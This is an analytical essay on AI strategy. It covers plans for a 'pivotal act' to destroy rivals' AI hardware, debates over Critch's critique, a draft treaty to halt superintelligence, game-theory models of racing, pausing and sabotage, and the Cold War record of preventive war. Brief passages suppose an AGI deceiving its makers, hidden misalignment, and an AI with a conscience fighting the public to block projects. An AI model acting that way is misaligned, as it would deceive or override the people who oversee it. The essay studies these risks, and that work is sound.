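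*Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that the United States could lower the risk of war by deciding not to threaten its adversaries' existence, even if it had AI that would let it overpower them. Making them more confident of its restraint might be enough to keep them from attacking first. This would be hard for a state planning a pivotal act, because it would have to reassure others that it means no harm while intending to shut down their most important technology by force.

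### Critch's case against planning a pivotal act

Critch rejects the argument that the first team to build safe AGI should use it to destroy everyone else's hardware. He had heard this argument from dozens of people, at least a dozen of whom told him they were not joking. He accepts its premises that AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully, and that somebody will probably build an unsafe AGI if the world lets other projects continue after the first safe one.

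He thinks the argument wrongly assumes that the team has to do everything itself. A company will probably develop other surprising capabilities before it gets to AGI. It can show these to neutral, influential outsiders who hadn't thought them possible and who can then help bring in regulation, so nobody has to act alone at the last minute with an extremely powerful AI.

The rest of Critch's case is mostly about the years when the team only intends the act. A company with such a plan has to recruit people who will tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. They will find it hard to work in good faith with other institutions, which will stop wanting to work with them. Members of the team will also trust one another less. As the team grows, they know one another less well, and people leave for other companies. A new employee who voices an ordinary outside opinion may seem likely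 to betray the plan. If the team does get a powerful technology, its members will feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can shut them down or defend themselves. Critch thinks this would make it hard to prevent rash acts, including some that increase the risk of extinction.

Rivals will hear of a company's plan to shut them down, if only from former employees, and they too will behave worse. They will race harder and take more risks, because coming second would mean being shut down. Their staff may also fear for their lives, since an attack on hardware can go wrong and hurt people.

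Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. He has in mind an AGI that has leaked onto the internet, or an irresponsible nation that is building one unsafely. But he objects to AGI developers planning this themselves. Using an AGI to do it adds the danger that the AGI might be deceiving its makers, though Herd's scenario assumes it is not.

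In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch agreed with Yudkowsky that no act weak enough to be safe would be strong enough to stop all other AGI. He took this as a reason not to let a single actor try. Instead, several states and companies could each do part of the work. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. One institution might design the emitters and others install them in their own countries, so nobody would have reason to fear that a single laboratory was about to transform the world. Critch argued that this would be safer and more practical than one institution acting alone, but he did not predict that it would succeed.

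Most of these harms come from holding the intention for years, so a company that never planned a pivotal act and then found itself able to carry one out would have avoided nearly all of them. One reader proposed a norm that people should not found a company in order to commit a pivotal act, but that a good person who happens to be able to commit one should do so. But rivals can learn of the norm too. If they expect the leader to act as soon as it can, they have the same reasons for fear and haste as if it had announced a plan.

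### The replies to Critch

Yudkowsky answered that the immune system sounded less frightening than burning GPUs only because Critch had left it vague. He asked how the world dictatorship running the emitters would monitor every computer, and what violence it would use on countries that refused. Another commenter said that a system in the United States might detect a rogue AI in China or Russia and fire what amounts to a missile at it, perhaps because of a false alarm. A third suspected that anything complex enough to recognise rogue AI would also be complex enough for a superhuman hacker to break into.

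These questions are fair, because spreading the work among many institutions doesn't remove the coercion. Critch would presumably reply that it matters who does the coercing. A network that states have agreed to build, each on its own territory, has at least some claim to legitimacy, and no single company controls it.

Others doubted that the outsiders would help. One critic pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Governments had not banned it, even though they knew what a plague looks like, people had shown them how alarming the research is, and there was much less money in it than in AI. About a year later the same critic conceded that he should lose some credit for this comparison, because governments had moved at least marginally closer to stopping AI work. On the EA Forum, where Critch also posted the piece, a reader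 wrote that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. The reader thought the people Critch criticised were just much more pessimistic than he was about persuading global institutions, and had committed no fallacy.

The critic who raised gain-of-function research also complained that Critch had listed the downsides of planning to act alone without comparing them with the odds of getting governments to act together. The critic thought that aiming for a unilateral act made success several orders of magnitude more likely, even allowing for how others would react. Critch answered that nobody can judge the act apart from the events leading up to it, because a team can't reach the point of acting without causing fear and panic. Neither offered a way to estimate the odds. Another reader thought Critch exaggerated the effect on the race, which already had many other causes.

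The most useful reply may be one on the EA Forum that treated the choice as a trade-off between technical ability and political power. Unlimited supply of either would remove the need for the other, but any realistic plan will need some of both, and more of one when the other is short. Critch liked this argument. It also applies to companies and states, since a company starts with more technical ability and a state with far more political power. The first developer most likely to act may therefore be a company and a state working together.

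### Who would be harmed by success

A successful pivotal act leaves one group with the only AI of its kind and the means to keep it that way. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues write that if a private company builds superintelligence under present conditions and manages to align it, "perhaps 1-10 individuals" would control it. They see few mechanisms that could then prevent permanent authoritarian rule.

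Past dictatorships have ended in revolt, defeat by another state or a quarrel over the succession. But a pivotal act removes foreign rivals, and machines that obey orders don't mutiny. The citizens of the winning state may be little safer than anybody else, because an AI that can overpower foreign armies can also overpower a domestic opposition, and the government would depend much less on its people's cooperation.

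Some defenders of pivotal acts reply that the group could do the minimum needed to end the danger and then leave all larger decisions to a wider process. Herd similarly hopes that the first developers will eventually hand control to an AI that has good values of its own. A reader of *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* objected that nobody could undo that handover. The reader argued that people disagree about which values are correct, and that even good values may have effects no one foresees, as the industrial revolution led to climate change. The reader preferred an AI that takes its instructions from something like a UN commission, which would keep the arrangement reversible, provided that whoever held the AI first was willing to hand it over.

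The public might resist even a well-meant intervention. In the same discussion, the participants considered an AI with an artificial conscience whose job includes blocking dangerous AI projects. This works if people support it. If they don't, the AI may refuse to fight them and so fail to stop the projects, or it may fight them for their own safety, and they will no longer regard it as good. An AI that simply follows instructions has no such scruples, but its owners would face the same hostility, especially from people who never believed in the danger and see only the use of force. An elected government might not act for fear of this hostility. If it had already acted, it might respond with repression, which could make an emergency measure permanent even if nobody had planned it.

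### An agreed halt

Governments could agree on a halt and enforce it jointly to prevent any one group from ruling. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people continue to use existing AI.

The agreement would limit training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Anyone could train a model with fewer than 10²² operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need approval and monitoring, and anything larger would be illegal. The upper limit is lower than the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system.

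They would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, though they admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. Better algorithms cut the number of operations needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anybody could then train it without permission. A single invention can also bring about two years' worth of progress, as the transformer did.

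To check compliance, the coalition would first have to find the chips. Intelligence agencies and police would trace sales, look for unusual electricity use, listen to whistleblowers and demand inspections. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would need constant physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that report how the chips are used. Research is harder to check, but only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them. Governments could also watch for new methods in the training runs that the agreement allows.

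Members would first restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to countries that stayed out of the treaty. If a state or a rogue group still worked towards superintelligence, members would use diplomacy and sanctions, and then "other means at their disposal to disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. Scher and colleagues compare this with past interventions against countries that broke arms-control agreements. As a last resort, the treaty would therefore allow some of the same acts that Critch's opponents would leave to the first developer. Under the treaty, however, other states would know the rules in advance and could comply, and no company would decide alone whom to attack.

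This plan would take effect earlier than Herd's moratorium, which the first developers would declare only once they had AGI. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone has AI that can automate AI research, because after that point controls on training would no longer be enough. Governments would also have to control how people run AI, which is much more invasive. However, stopping that early would require leaders to act on a danger they haven't yet seen.

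Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the full agreement does not exist, and they propose building up to it through smaller confidence-building steps. They want a halt mainly because they expect AI makers to fail at alignment, a reason that does not apply in Herd's scenario. They argue that a halt would also help against misuse, war and concentrated power. They respond to the charge that tracking chips and researchers invites authoritarian abuse by arguing that the present course is far more likely to end in authoritarian rule.

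*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that voluntary agreements to pause are unlikely to work because they don't reduce what each side gains by moving first. The draft treaty tries to change this with inspections and penalties, which might well restrain a small country. But if China or the United States broke the agreement, only the other would be strong enough to punish it, and it would face the same poor intelligence and risk of nuclear war as it would without a treaty. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders who suspect a secret project may have to decide whether to abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves.

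## Game-theory models of racing, pausing and sabotage

A government considering holding back on self-improving AI has to guess what its rivals will do, while they make the same guess about it. Game theory is the mathematics of such decisions. The modeller lists the players, their choices and what each player gets from every combination of choices, then looks for equilibria, which are combinations where no player can do better by changing only its own choice.

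The game theorist Vincent Conitzer (2026) applied this method to the decision to start RSI in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*. In October 2026 he had attended an event where some people called that decision a Prisoner's Dilemma and others disagreed. He built a model to see what determines whether it is one.

### Conitzer's game

Each of two players either starts RSI or abstains. A player who starts it gains 1, and each RSI process does expected damage *r* to each player. Expected damage is the size of a loss multiplied by its chance, so *r* = 3/4 could mean a 0.75 per cent chance of a loss a hundred times as large as the benefit. Conitzer first assumes that the damage from two processes adds up. In each cell of the table, A's payoff comes first.

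| | B starts RSI | B abstains |
|---|---|---|
| A starts RSI | 1 − 2r, 1 − 2r | 1 − r, −r |
| A abstains | −r, 1 − r | 0, 0 |

Starting RSI changes A's own payoff by 1 − r whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so each should start if r is below 1 and abstain if it is above 1. But if both start, each suffers the damage from two processes, and both would prefer that neither had started if r is above 1/2. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma only when r is between 1/2 and 1. Conitzer worked through three values of r: one below that range, one within it and one above it. The next table gives A's payoffs for each, with a last column for a version in which the damage isn't additive.

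| | r = 1/4 | r = 3/4 | r = 3/2 | r = 3/2, damage doesn't add up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both start | 1/2 | −1/2 | −2 | −1/2 |
| Only A starts | 3/4 | 1/4 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Only B starts | −1/4 | −3/4 | −3/2 | −3/2 |
| Neither starts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At r = 1/4, both players start RSI and both are better off. At r = 3/4, both start and get −1/2, although both would have got 0 if neither had started. At r = 3/2, neither starts, because starting hurts a player more than it helps, even if the rival has already started. Conitzer remarks that most people at the event would have put r much higher than that.

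In the last column, either every RSI process ends humanity or none does, and nobody knows which. A second process therefore adds no danger. If its rival has started, a player already faces the whole risk and does better to start too and collect the benefit, for a payoff of −1/2 instead of −3/2. If its rival abstains, the player does better to abstain. The game has two equilibria, one in which both start and one in which neither does. Game theorists call it a Stag Hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together.

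Conitzer thinks the right model is probably somewhere between these extremes. If, for example, a second process adds half as much damage as the first, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when r is between 2/3 and 1 and has two equilibria when r is between 1 and 2. When r is above 2, abstaining is best whatever the rival does. People who disagree about which game this is may therefore disagree only about the value of r.

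Conitzer thinks the last column fits the following story better than a stag hunt. Two people who like candles rent the two halves of a house that may be extremely flammable. If it is, a candle in either half will burn the whole house down, so a tenant living there alone would never light one. But a tenant whose neighbour lights candles anyway gains nothing by going without. Conitzer calls this situation crazy, and the best explanation he can find is habit. The tenants had always lit tiny, harmless candles, and then one day only very large ones were available. Similarly, AI developers have got used to everyone pushing ahead with weaker systems, so they expect everyone to push ahead with RSI.

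The type of game affects what an agreement would need. A Stag Hunt is a "trust dilemma", as *The Manhattan Trap* calls it, so inspection may be enough, whereas a Prisoner's Dilemma also calls for penalties.

Herd's scenario is closer to the version in which damage adds up. If AI obeys its owner, a second owner adds danger because either of them might order an attack. Conitzer's flammable house better fits a flaw that all such AI would share, such as hidden misalignment.

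Neither player in this game can interfere with the other. Conitzer also warns that "pressing the button" is an abstraction. RSI may arrive gradually, with no single moment of decision, unless people create one by agreeing on a clear red line.

### A prize that only one country can win

Both of Conitzer's players can benefit from RSI. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, instead assumes that exactly one of two countries will develop AGI. The winner gets a payoff of A and the loser gets a smaller payoff, B. Each country either works at a baseline pace or accelerates by neglecting safety. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, each country's payoff falls by c, which represents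 dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war.

Accelerating while the other country doesn't is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B) before subtracting the cost c. If that is more than c, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. With invented values of A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the threshold is c = 2. Above it, restraint by both countries becomes an equilibrium, but acceleration by both remains one however large c is, because a country whose rival is accelerating incurs the cost whether or not it accelerates too. Two governments that both expect catastrophe could therefore still race if each is sure that the other will.

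Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Let p be the chance that it doesn't arrive in a given round, C the ordinary return a country earns in that round if both are careful, and F the return it earns by accelerating alone. Restraint is an equilibrium if

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

With the invented values above and c = 1, the second bracket equals 1. If p is 0.9, careful development has to be worth only 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone. If p is 0.5, the difference has to be 1, about nine times as large. Agreement is therefore easier while AGI still looks far away.

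Caution may never be the better choice in the meantime, since a company that gets ahead can sell a better product. But each country might threaten to accelerate permanently as soon as the other does. If AGI is far enough away, this threat can keep both countries cautious, provided they do better when both develop carefully than when both accelerate.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, show how much can depend on one payoff. They oppose the view that states face a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does. They argue that the winner of a race might not dominate anyone, because rivals can steal its model or sabotage its data centres, and that racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. In their revised version, a state gets 3 if it races alone, the same as if neither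 races, and only 1 if both do.

A state then no longer gains by being the only one to race. But racing never leaves it worse off, and if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing too and 0 by holding back. The case for restraint therefore depends on the rival being likely to hold back too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state's own restraint makes its rival's restraint more likely, and that a state that races because it thinks a race is inevitable may cause one.

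### The leader pauses and the laggard races

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race to superintelligence between a frontrunner and a laggard. It builds on *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman that was the first to model mathematically the idea that competing teams will skimp on safety. The 2026 paper replaces the earlier model's sliding scale of safety with a choice between racing and pausing, and it allows a catastrophe to be worse than losing the race.

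Their result depends on four quantities:

- The capability gap determines how likely the frontrunner is to win if both states make the same choice.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where a safe loss is as good as a safe win, to 1, where the winner takes all.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is measured against the value of a safe win, which is 1.
- Technological uncertainty is how unsure everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence, or whether anyone can. The greater it is, the less a lead guarantees victory.

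A state that pauses takes every precaution, so if it wins, it wins safely. A state that races moves faster but has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, a figure that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. The "moratorium" in this model is a slow and careful race, because even if both states pause, one of them eventually builds superintelligence.

The algebra in the paper's appendix implies that each state should pause if C is greater than mp − 1, where p is its chance of losing if both states make the same choice. The multiplier m is a(1 − exp(−b))/0.15 if the rival pauses and 0.85a(exp(b) − 1)/0.15 if the rival races, where a is the winner's advantage and b is 0.15 divided by the uncertainty. If the winner takes all and the uncertainty is 0.1, m is about 5.2 if the rival pauses and 19.7 if it races. A state therefore needs a greater fear of catastrophe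 before it will pause if it is more likely to lose or if its rival is racing. The table applies this rule to two evenly matched states and to a pair in which the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning.

| Cost of losing control (C) | Evenly matched | Leader has an 88% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 5 | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
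| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

Roussel and colleagues call these outcomes Preemption, where both race; Trust, where there are two equilibria; Subversion, where only the leader pauses; and Safe Harmony, where both pause. A pause is easier when uncertainty is greater or the winner's advantage is smaller. For evenly matched states, doubling uncertainty from 0.1 to 0.2 means that a mutual pause becomes an equilibrium at a cost of about 0.8 rather than about 1.6.

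Subversion is the outcome most relevant to Herd's question, because it shows what may happen to a scrupulous first developer. In the table's case where C is 2, if both states raced, the leader would win 88 per cent of the time and the chance of catastrophe would be 15 per cent. If only the leader pauses, its chance of winning falls to 62 per cent, but the chance of catastrophe falls to under 6 per cent, because catastrophe now happens only if the laggard wins and then loses control. On balance, the leader is better off pausing. The laggard has no reason to pause too, because racing against a paused leader raises its own chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent.

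The leader could try to persuade the laggard that losing control would be worse than it thinks. In this example, the laggard would stop racing if it put C, the harm from losing control, above about 3.6. The leader could also make losing the race less bad for the laggard. If the laggard could rely on getting 35 per cent of the value of a safe win even after losing, it would pause with C still at 2. But it would have to trust the leader's promise, and by then nobody could force the leader to keep it.

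A real leader might also sabotage the laggard, but the model doesn't include that choice. It also can't represent the spread that worries Herd, because the race stops as soon as one state has superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser might later build its own, which would change both the risk and the players' choices. They also expect a pause to be rational in fewer cases with more than two players. If alignment works, as Herd assumes, much of the 15 per cent risk disappears, along with the leader's main reason in this model for slowing down.

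### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), introduced mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a standoff in which any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering an attack. Nuclear deterrence relies mostly on the threat of punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of making the project fail, which strategists call deterrence by denial.

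The possible attacks escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical strikes on data centres, and finally to broader hostilities that threaten more than AI. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that escalating one step at a time gives the other side a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether a milder measure is enough.

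The threat of sabotage must specify what would trigger it. Hendrycks has suggested thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, which is close to RSI in the strict sense. He expects this stage to last for months, long enough for a rival to notice and disrupt it.

According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the proposal relies on four kinds of preparation. The rivals have to communicate and verify what they tell each other, and be able to watch each other's projects. Each has to develop sabotage that works, and should build its data centres in rural areas, where an attack would endanger few civilians.

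Security must also fall within a narrow range. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) points out that projects must be secure enough to keep AI from terrorists and other non-state groups, but open enough for rival states to see what is happening and interfere. Today's training runs need many thousands of advanced chips, which makes them fairly easy to find and attack, but this could change. The paper rates the risk of misuse as low and the risk of war as high in a world where states can interfere with each other's projects.

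MAIM is partly a forecast. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates it as the claim that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival alone develops superintelligence, and will therefore stop the rival by force. Herd asks whether the first developer will attack those behind it, whereas under MAIM those behind attack the likely first developer before it has the AI that would let it win. If the forecast is right, there may never be a first developer with the time and safety to choose a pivotal act. If the sabotage fails, the developer will know that its rivals are willing to attack it, which gives it another reason to disarm them.

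Some game theory supports the forecast. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled the United States and China as players that can sabotage each other. Economic growth is highest if both cooperate, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then added the prospect of "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each made the competition worse. Abraham and colleagues found that repeated play had the opposite effect for patient countries, so the results depend heavily on how the models are built. Root found conditions that could support cooperation against the spread of AGI only after adding cumulative risks to everyone, including proliferation.

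### Whether the threat of sabotage would work

To sabotage a project in time, a rival has to know how far along it is. Spies can count chips and photograph data centres, but according to AI Frontiers this probably doesn't reveal enough, because a new algorithm or model design may matter as much as a new building. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because the company had done so much with relatively little computing power. Progress may also come in bursts, and intelligence agencies would have to follow a dozen or more laboratories, some with several sites.

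Overestimating or underestimating a rival's AI progress could be disastrous. AI Frontiers describes a scenario in which China stockpiles chips for a national cloud-computing service and the United States attacks, mistaking the stockpile for a bid for superintelligence. American agencies might also miss a breakthrough and do nothing. Each side knows the other may make such a mistake, which gives it one more reason to strike first.

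Better spying would reduce these mistakes, but a spy who can see how a rival's AI works may also be able to steal it, so the monitoring that MAIM requires could spread the technology. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, knowing more about a rival's progress can also make the race more dangerous.

The red line is hard to draw even with perfect information. MIRI notes that AI speeds up AI research gradually, so a state can approach full automation in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. A model that is better at ordinary programming is usually better at AI research too. Hendrycks and colleagues propose using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. MIRI argues that this is circular, because the threat isn't credible until a state can tell whether its rival has crossed the line, and it can't tell without the inspections.

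Even a well-timed attack may only delay the project. Developers can restore a copy of the model saved before the sabotage, and hardware is hard to destroy all at once. MIRI estimates that even Stuxnet affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. It also says that sabotage slowed AI projects but never halted them in the tabletop exercises its author had seen. Attacks on data centres also wouldn't stop people from finding better algorithms. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore expect deterrence to slow AI for a while, perhaps long enough for other safeguards to develop, but not to stop it.

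A state that protects its AI projects from sabotage makes escalation more likely. It could use AI to find and fix bugs in the projects' computers, and use guards and surveillance to keep saboteurs out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if covert sabotage stops working, rivals may have only missiles left. A government could then fire at a data centre in a nuclear-armed country because it wrongly believes that a dangerous model is being trained there. MIRI reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that the threat of a delay won't deter a state that thinks it is competing for permanent dominance, so rivals would also have to threaten punishment by attacking targets that have nothing to do with AI.

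The arrangement also requires leaders to believe that superintelligence would be decisive or extremely dangerous, that their rivals believe this too, and that those rivals will therefore attack. A government that regards AI as an ordinary industry might cross the line without realising that anyone would go to war over it.

These objections are strong against the claim that MAIM would be stable, but weaker against the forecast that states will try sabotage. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They think the right stabilising measures could turn this impulse into deterrence. On this view, states would still attempt sabotage without those measures, but it would be unmanaged. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum partly agree, saying that an unrestrained race would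 also raise the risk of nuclear escalation, but they can't tell which risk is greater.

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip-making or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Spies can see these more easily, and a state that acted against them would have more time to correct a mistake. This earlier line would delay some of the benefits of AI.

### When acting looks better than waiting

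A government that is considering preventive action has to compare the danger it would remove with the danger it would create. Let s be the chance that its action succeeds, q the chance of disaster if the rival proceeds, and L the loss in that disaster. Let e be the chance that acting leads to escalation, and W the loss from that. If the government waits, its expected loss is q × L. If it acts, the danger from the rival shrinks to (1 − s) × q × L, but it takes on an expected loss of e × W. It does better to act if

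s × q × L > e × W.

Some invented figures illustrate the rule. Suppose that the action has a 50 per cent chance of success, that disaster has a 20 per cent chance if the rival proceeds, that the chance of escalation to war is 15 per cent, and that a war would do half as much harm as the disaster, L. Acting then removes an expected loss of 0.10L and adds one of 0.075L, so the government should act. If the chance of disaster is only 10 per cent, acting removes 0.05L and the government should wait. The two losses are equal when the chance of disaster is 15 per cent. Two leaders with the same intelligence and weapons could therefore make opposite decisions if one put the chance of disaster at 20 per cent and the other at 10.

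The objections to MAIM change the other figures. If sabotage would only delay the rival, s might be 0.25 instead of 0.5, and sabotage would no longer be worthwhile even at a 20 per cent chance of disaster. If hardened defences leave missiles as the only means of sabotage, e rises as well. A first developer trying to prevent all further spread has a still harder task, because it must stop every project. If it had a 50 per cent chance of stopping each of three independent projects, it would have a one-in-eight chance of stopping all three, and each attempt would risk a war.

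But waiting also carries a risk of war. If the race would probably lead to conflict anyway, only the additional chance of escalation should count against acting. If that additional chance is 5 per cent rather than 15, acting adds an expected loss of only 0.025L and looks better than waiting even when the chance of disaster is 10 per cent.

Leaders are unlikely to know q, and according to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, that uncertainty might either strengthen the pressure for preventive action or discourage it.

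The same invented figures show how both could happen. Suppose a government thinks q is equally likely to be 5 or 35 per cent and expects to learn which within a year. Acting now brings an average gain of 0.025L. Waiting, and acting only if q proves to be high, brings an average gain of 0.05L, provided no disaster happens in the meantime. But if the rival is hardening its project and the chance of success will fall from 0.5 to 0.3 during that year, waiting brings only 0.015L, so the government should act at once despite its uncertainty.

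What counts as a disaster depends on who is deciding. For a government that most fears domination by a rival, q is the chance that the rival wins and uses its victory that way, which may be far higher than the chance that AI kills everyone. A company's managers might put W much higher than L if they expect to go to prison for the attempt.

### Where the numbers come from

These models can show which disagreements matter. For instance, if r is well above 2 whatever else is true, exactly how far damage adds up makes little difference, unless it hardly adds up at all. But none of the models measures how dangerous self-improving AI is. Conitzer chose values of r to show the different kinds of game, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of their payoffs matters. Roussel and colleagues took their 15 per cent from experts' opinions, and they admit that the studies behind it are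 considerably uncertain.

People may be estimating r for different outcomes, which a single r can't represent. At the October event, organised by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a group that tried to list the conditions under which starting RSI would make sense. The suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to ensuring that the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. He concluded that the members had different outcomes in mind. Some imagined a much stronger version of today's AI that stays mostly within computers, others an AI that runs factories and robots but still reasons in terms that people can follow, and others an AI whose thinking is as far beyond people as moving abroad is beyond a dog's understanding.

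The models also treat a state as one rational player. But as Roussel and colleagues point out, a president has elections to win, and what helps win them may be bad for the country in the long run. When a game has two equilibria, which one the players reach depends on what they expect of each other as well as on the payoffs. Those expectations depend on habit, trust and past conduct.

Leaders act on the dangers they perceive. Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more plausible because experts, governments and the public have grown more worried, which raises the perceived C even if the real one hasn't changed. But the same worry also raises q in the inequality for preventive action, so it strengthens the case for an attack as well as for a halt. A leader's choice between the two may depend on whether he believes the rival is worried too.

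## The historical record of nuclear monopoly and preventive attack

Only the United States had atomic bombs between August 1945, when it dropped two on Japan, and August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first. American leaders expected the Soviets to catch up, and had four years to share control of the technology, stop the Soviets by force or let them build a bomb. No country has come closer to the position that the first developer of self-improving AI would be in. Later governments that feared an enemy's nuclear programme faced a similar choice, often with a better chance of destroying it.

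### An offer to give up the monopoly

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would take over all dangerous atomic work, from uranium mines to the plants that made material for bombs, and would inspect every country for secret projects. Once these controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment, and no great power could veto it.

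The Soviet Union wanted the steps in the opposite order. Countries would ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months, then settle the details of inspection. Each government was asking the other to take the first risk. The American plan required the Soviets to admit inspectors while the United States kept its bombs, and Americans would still know how to make more after giving them up. The Soviet plan would have ended the American advantage before anybody could detect a secret Soviet programme, such as the one Stalin had ordered two weeks after Hiroshima.

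The UN's atomic energy commission approved the Baruch Plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then stalled in the Security Council, where the Soviets had a veto.

The moratorium that Herd hopes for closely resembles this plan, in that the leader offers a halt, shares the benefits and helps to enforce the rules. In 1946 both governments already knew that atomic bombs were dangerous. They disagreed about who should give up an advantage first, and a clearer view of the danger wouldn't have settled that. The United States could not impose its terms, but a first developer with self-improving AI might be able to.

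### The calls for preventive war

Between 1945 and 1948 the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should press Stalin to accept international control of nuclear weapons and threaten war if he refused. Russell expected the threat to work, but he thought a war before the Soviets had the bomb would be less terrible than one afterwards. John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, favoured an early attack.

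According to the historian Gentile, the idea of preventive attack was widespread among American military planners, but they were often cryptic about it because Americans thought of themselves as people who never strike first. Politicians were careful too. When the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, called in a 1950 speech for a war to force other countries to cooperate for peace, the State Department disowned the speech.

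Besides moral objections, the United States had practical reasons for restraint. It had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948 and had sent most of its wartime army home, while Soviet troops could have overrun Western Europe. A committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, reported in May 1949 that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The decision also didn't seem urgent. In July 1949 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one eight weeks later.

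American officials took preventive war more seriously after the nuclear monopoly had ended, as the historian Marc Trachtenberg showed in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988). The asset was America's lead in nuclear weapons, which would lose its value as the Soviet arsenal grew, and some officials wanted a showdown before that happened. The United States was too weak for one in 1950, when it had only begun to rearm, but by 1953 it was far stronger. In September 1953, President Eisenhower wondered whether his duty to future generations might require him to start a war at the best available moment. By the end of 1954, his government had formally rejected preventive war.

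This history fits Herd's original forecast, that the first developers may not act, better than his revised one. But it is weak evidence about whether they would be willing to act, because nobody could show Truman a plan that would probably have worked. It also suggests that leaders may not feel much pressure to act until a rival has caught up.

### The debate over China's bomb

President Kennedy had a much larger arsenal and, in China, a weaker opponent. In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be intolerable and that the United States should be prepared to act unless China stopped. Bundy later dismissed the discussions of an attack as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified documents to show that the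 discussions went well beyond talk.

In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs sent a list of options that included sabotage, a blockade, conventional bombing and a tactical nuclear strike on a Chinese target. They called open force unrealistic, but thought Soviet support might make the difference between escalation and a quick Chinese surrender. Kennedy's envoy raised the matter with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in July. Khrushchev wasn't interested, and said having the bomb would make China "more restrained".

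Kennedy then turned to Taiwan, whose government still hoped to retake the mainland. Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's ruler, proposed a commando raid. Kennedy asked him whether aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men to the nuclear plant at Baotou without being shot down. By December the Joint Chiefs had a plan for conventional bombing, but it required so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack instead.

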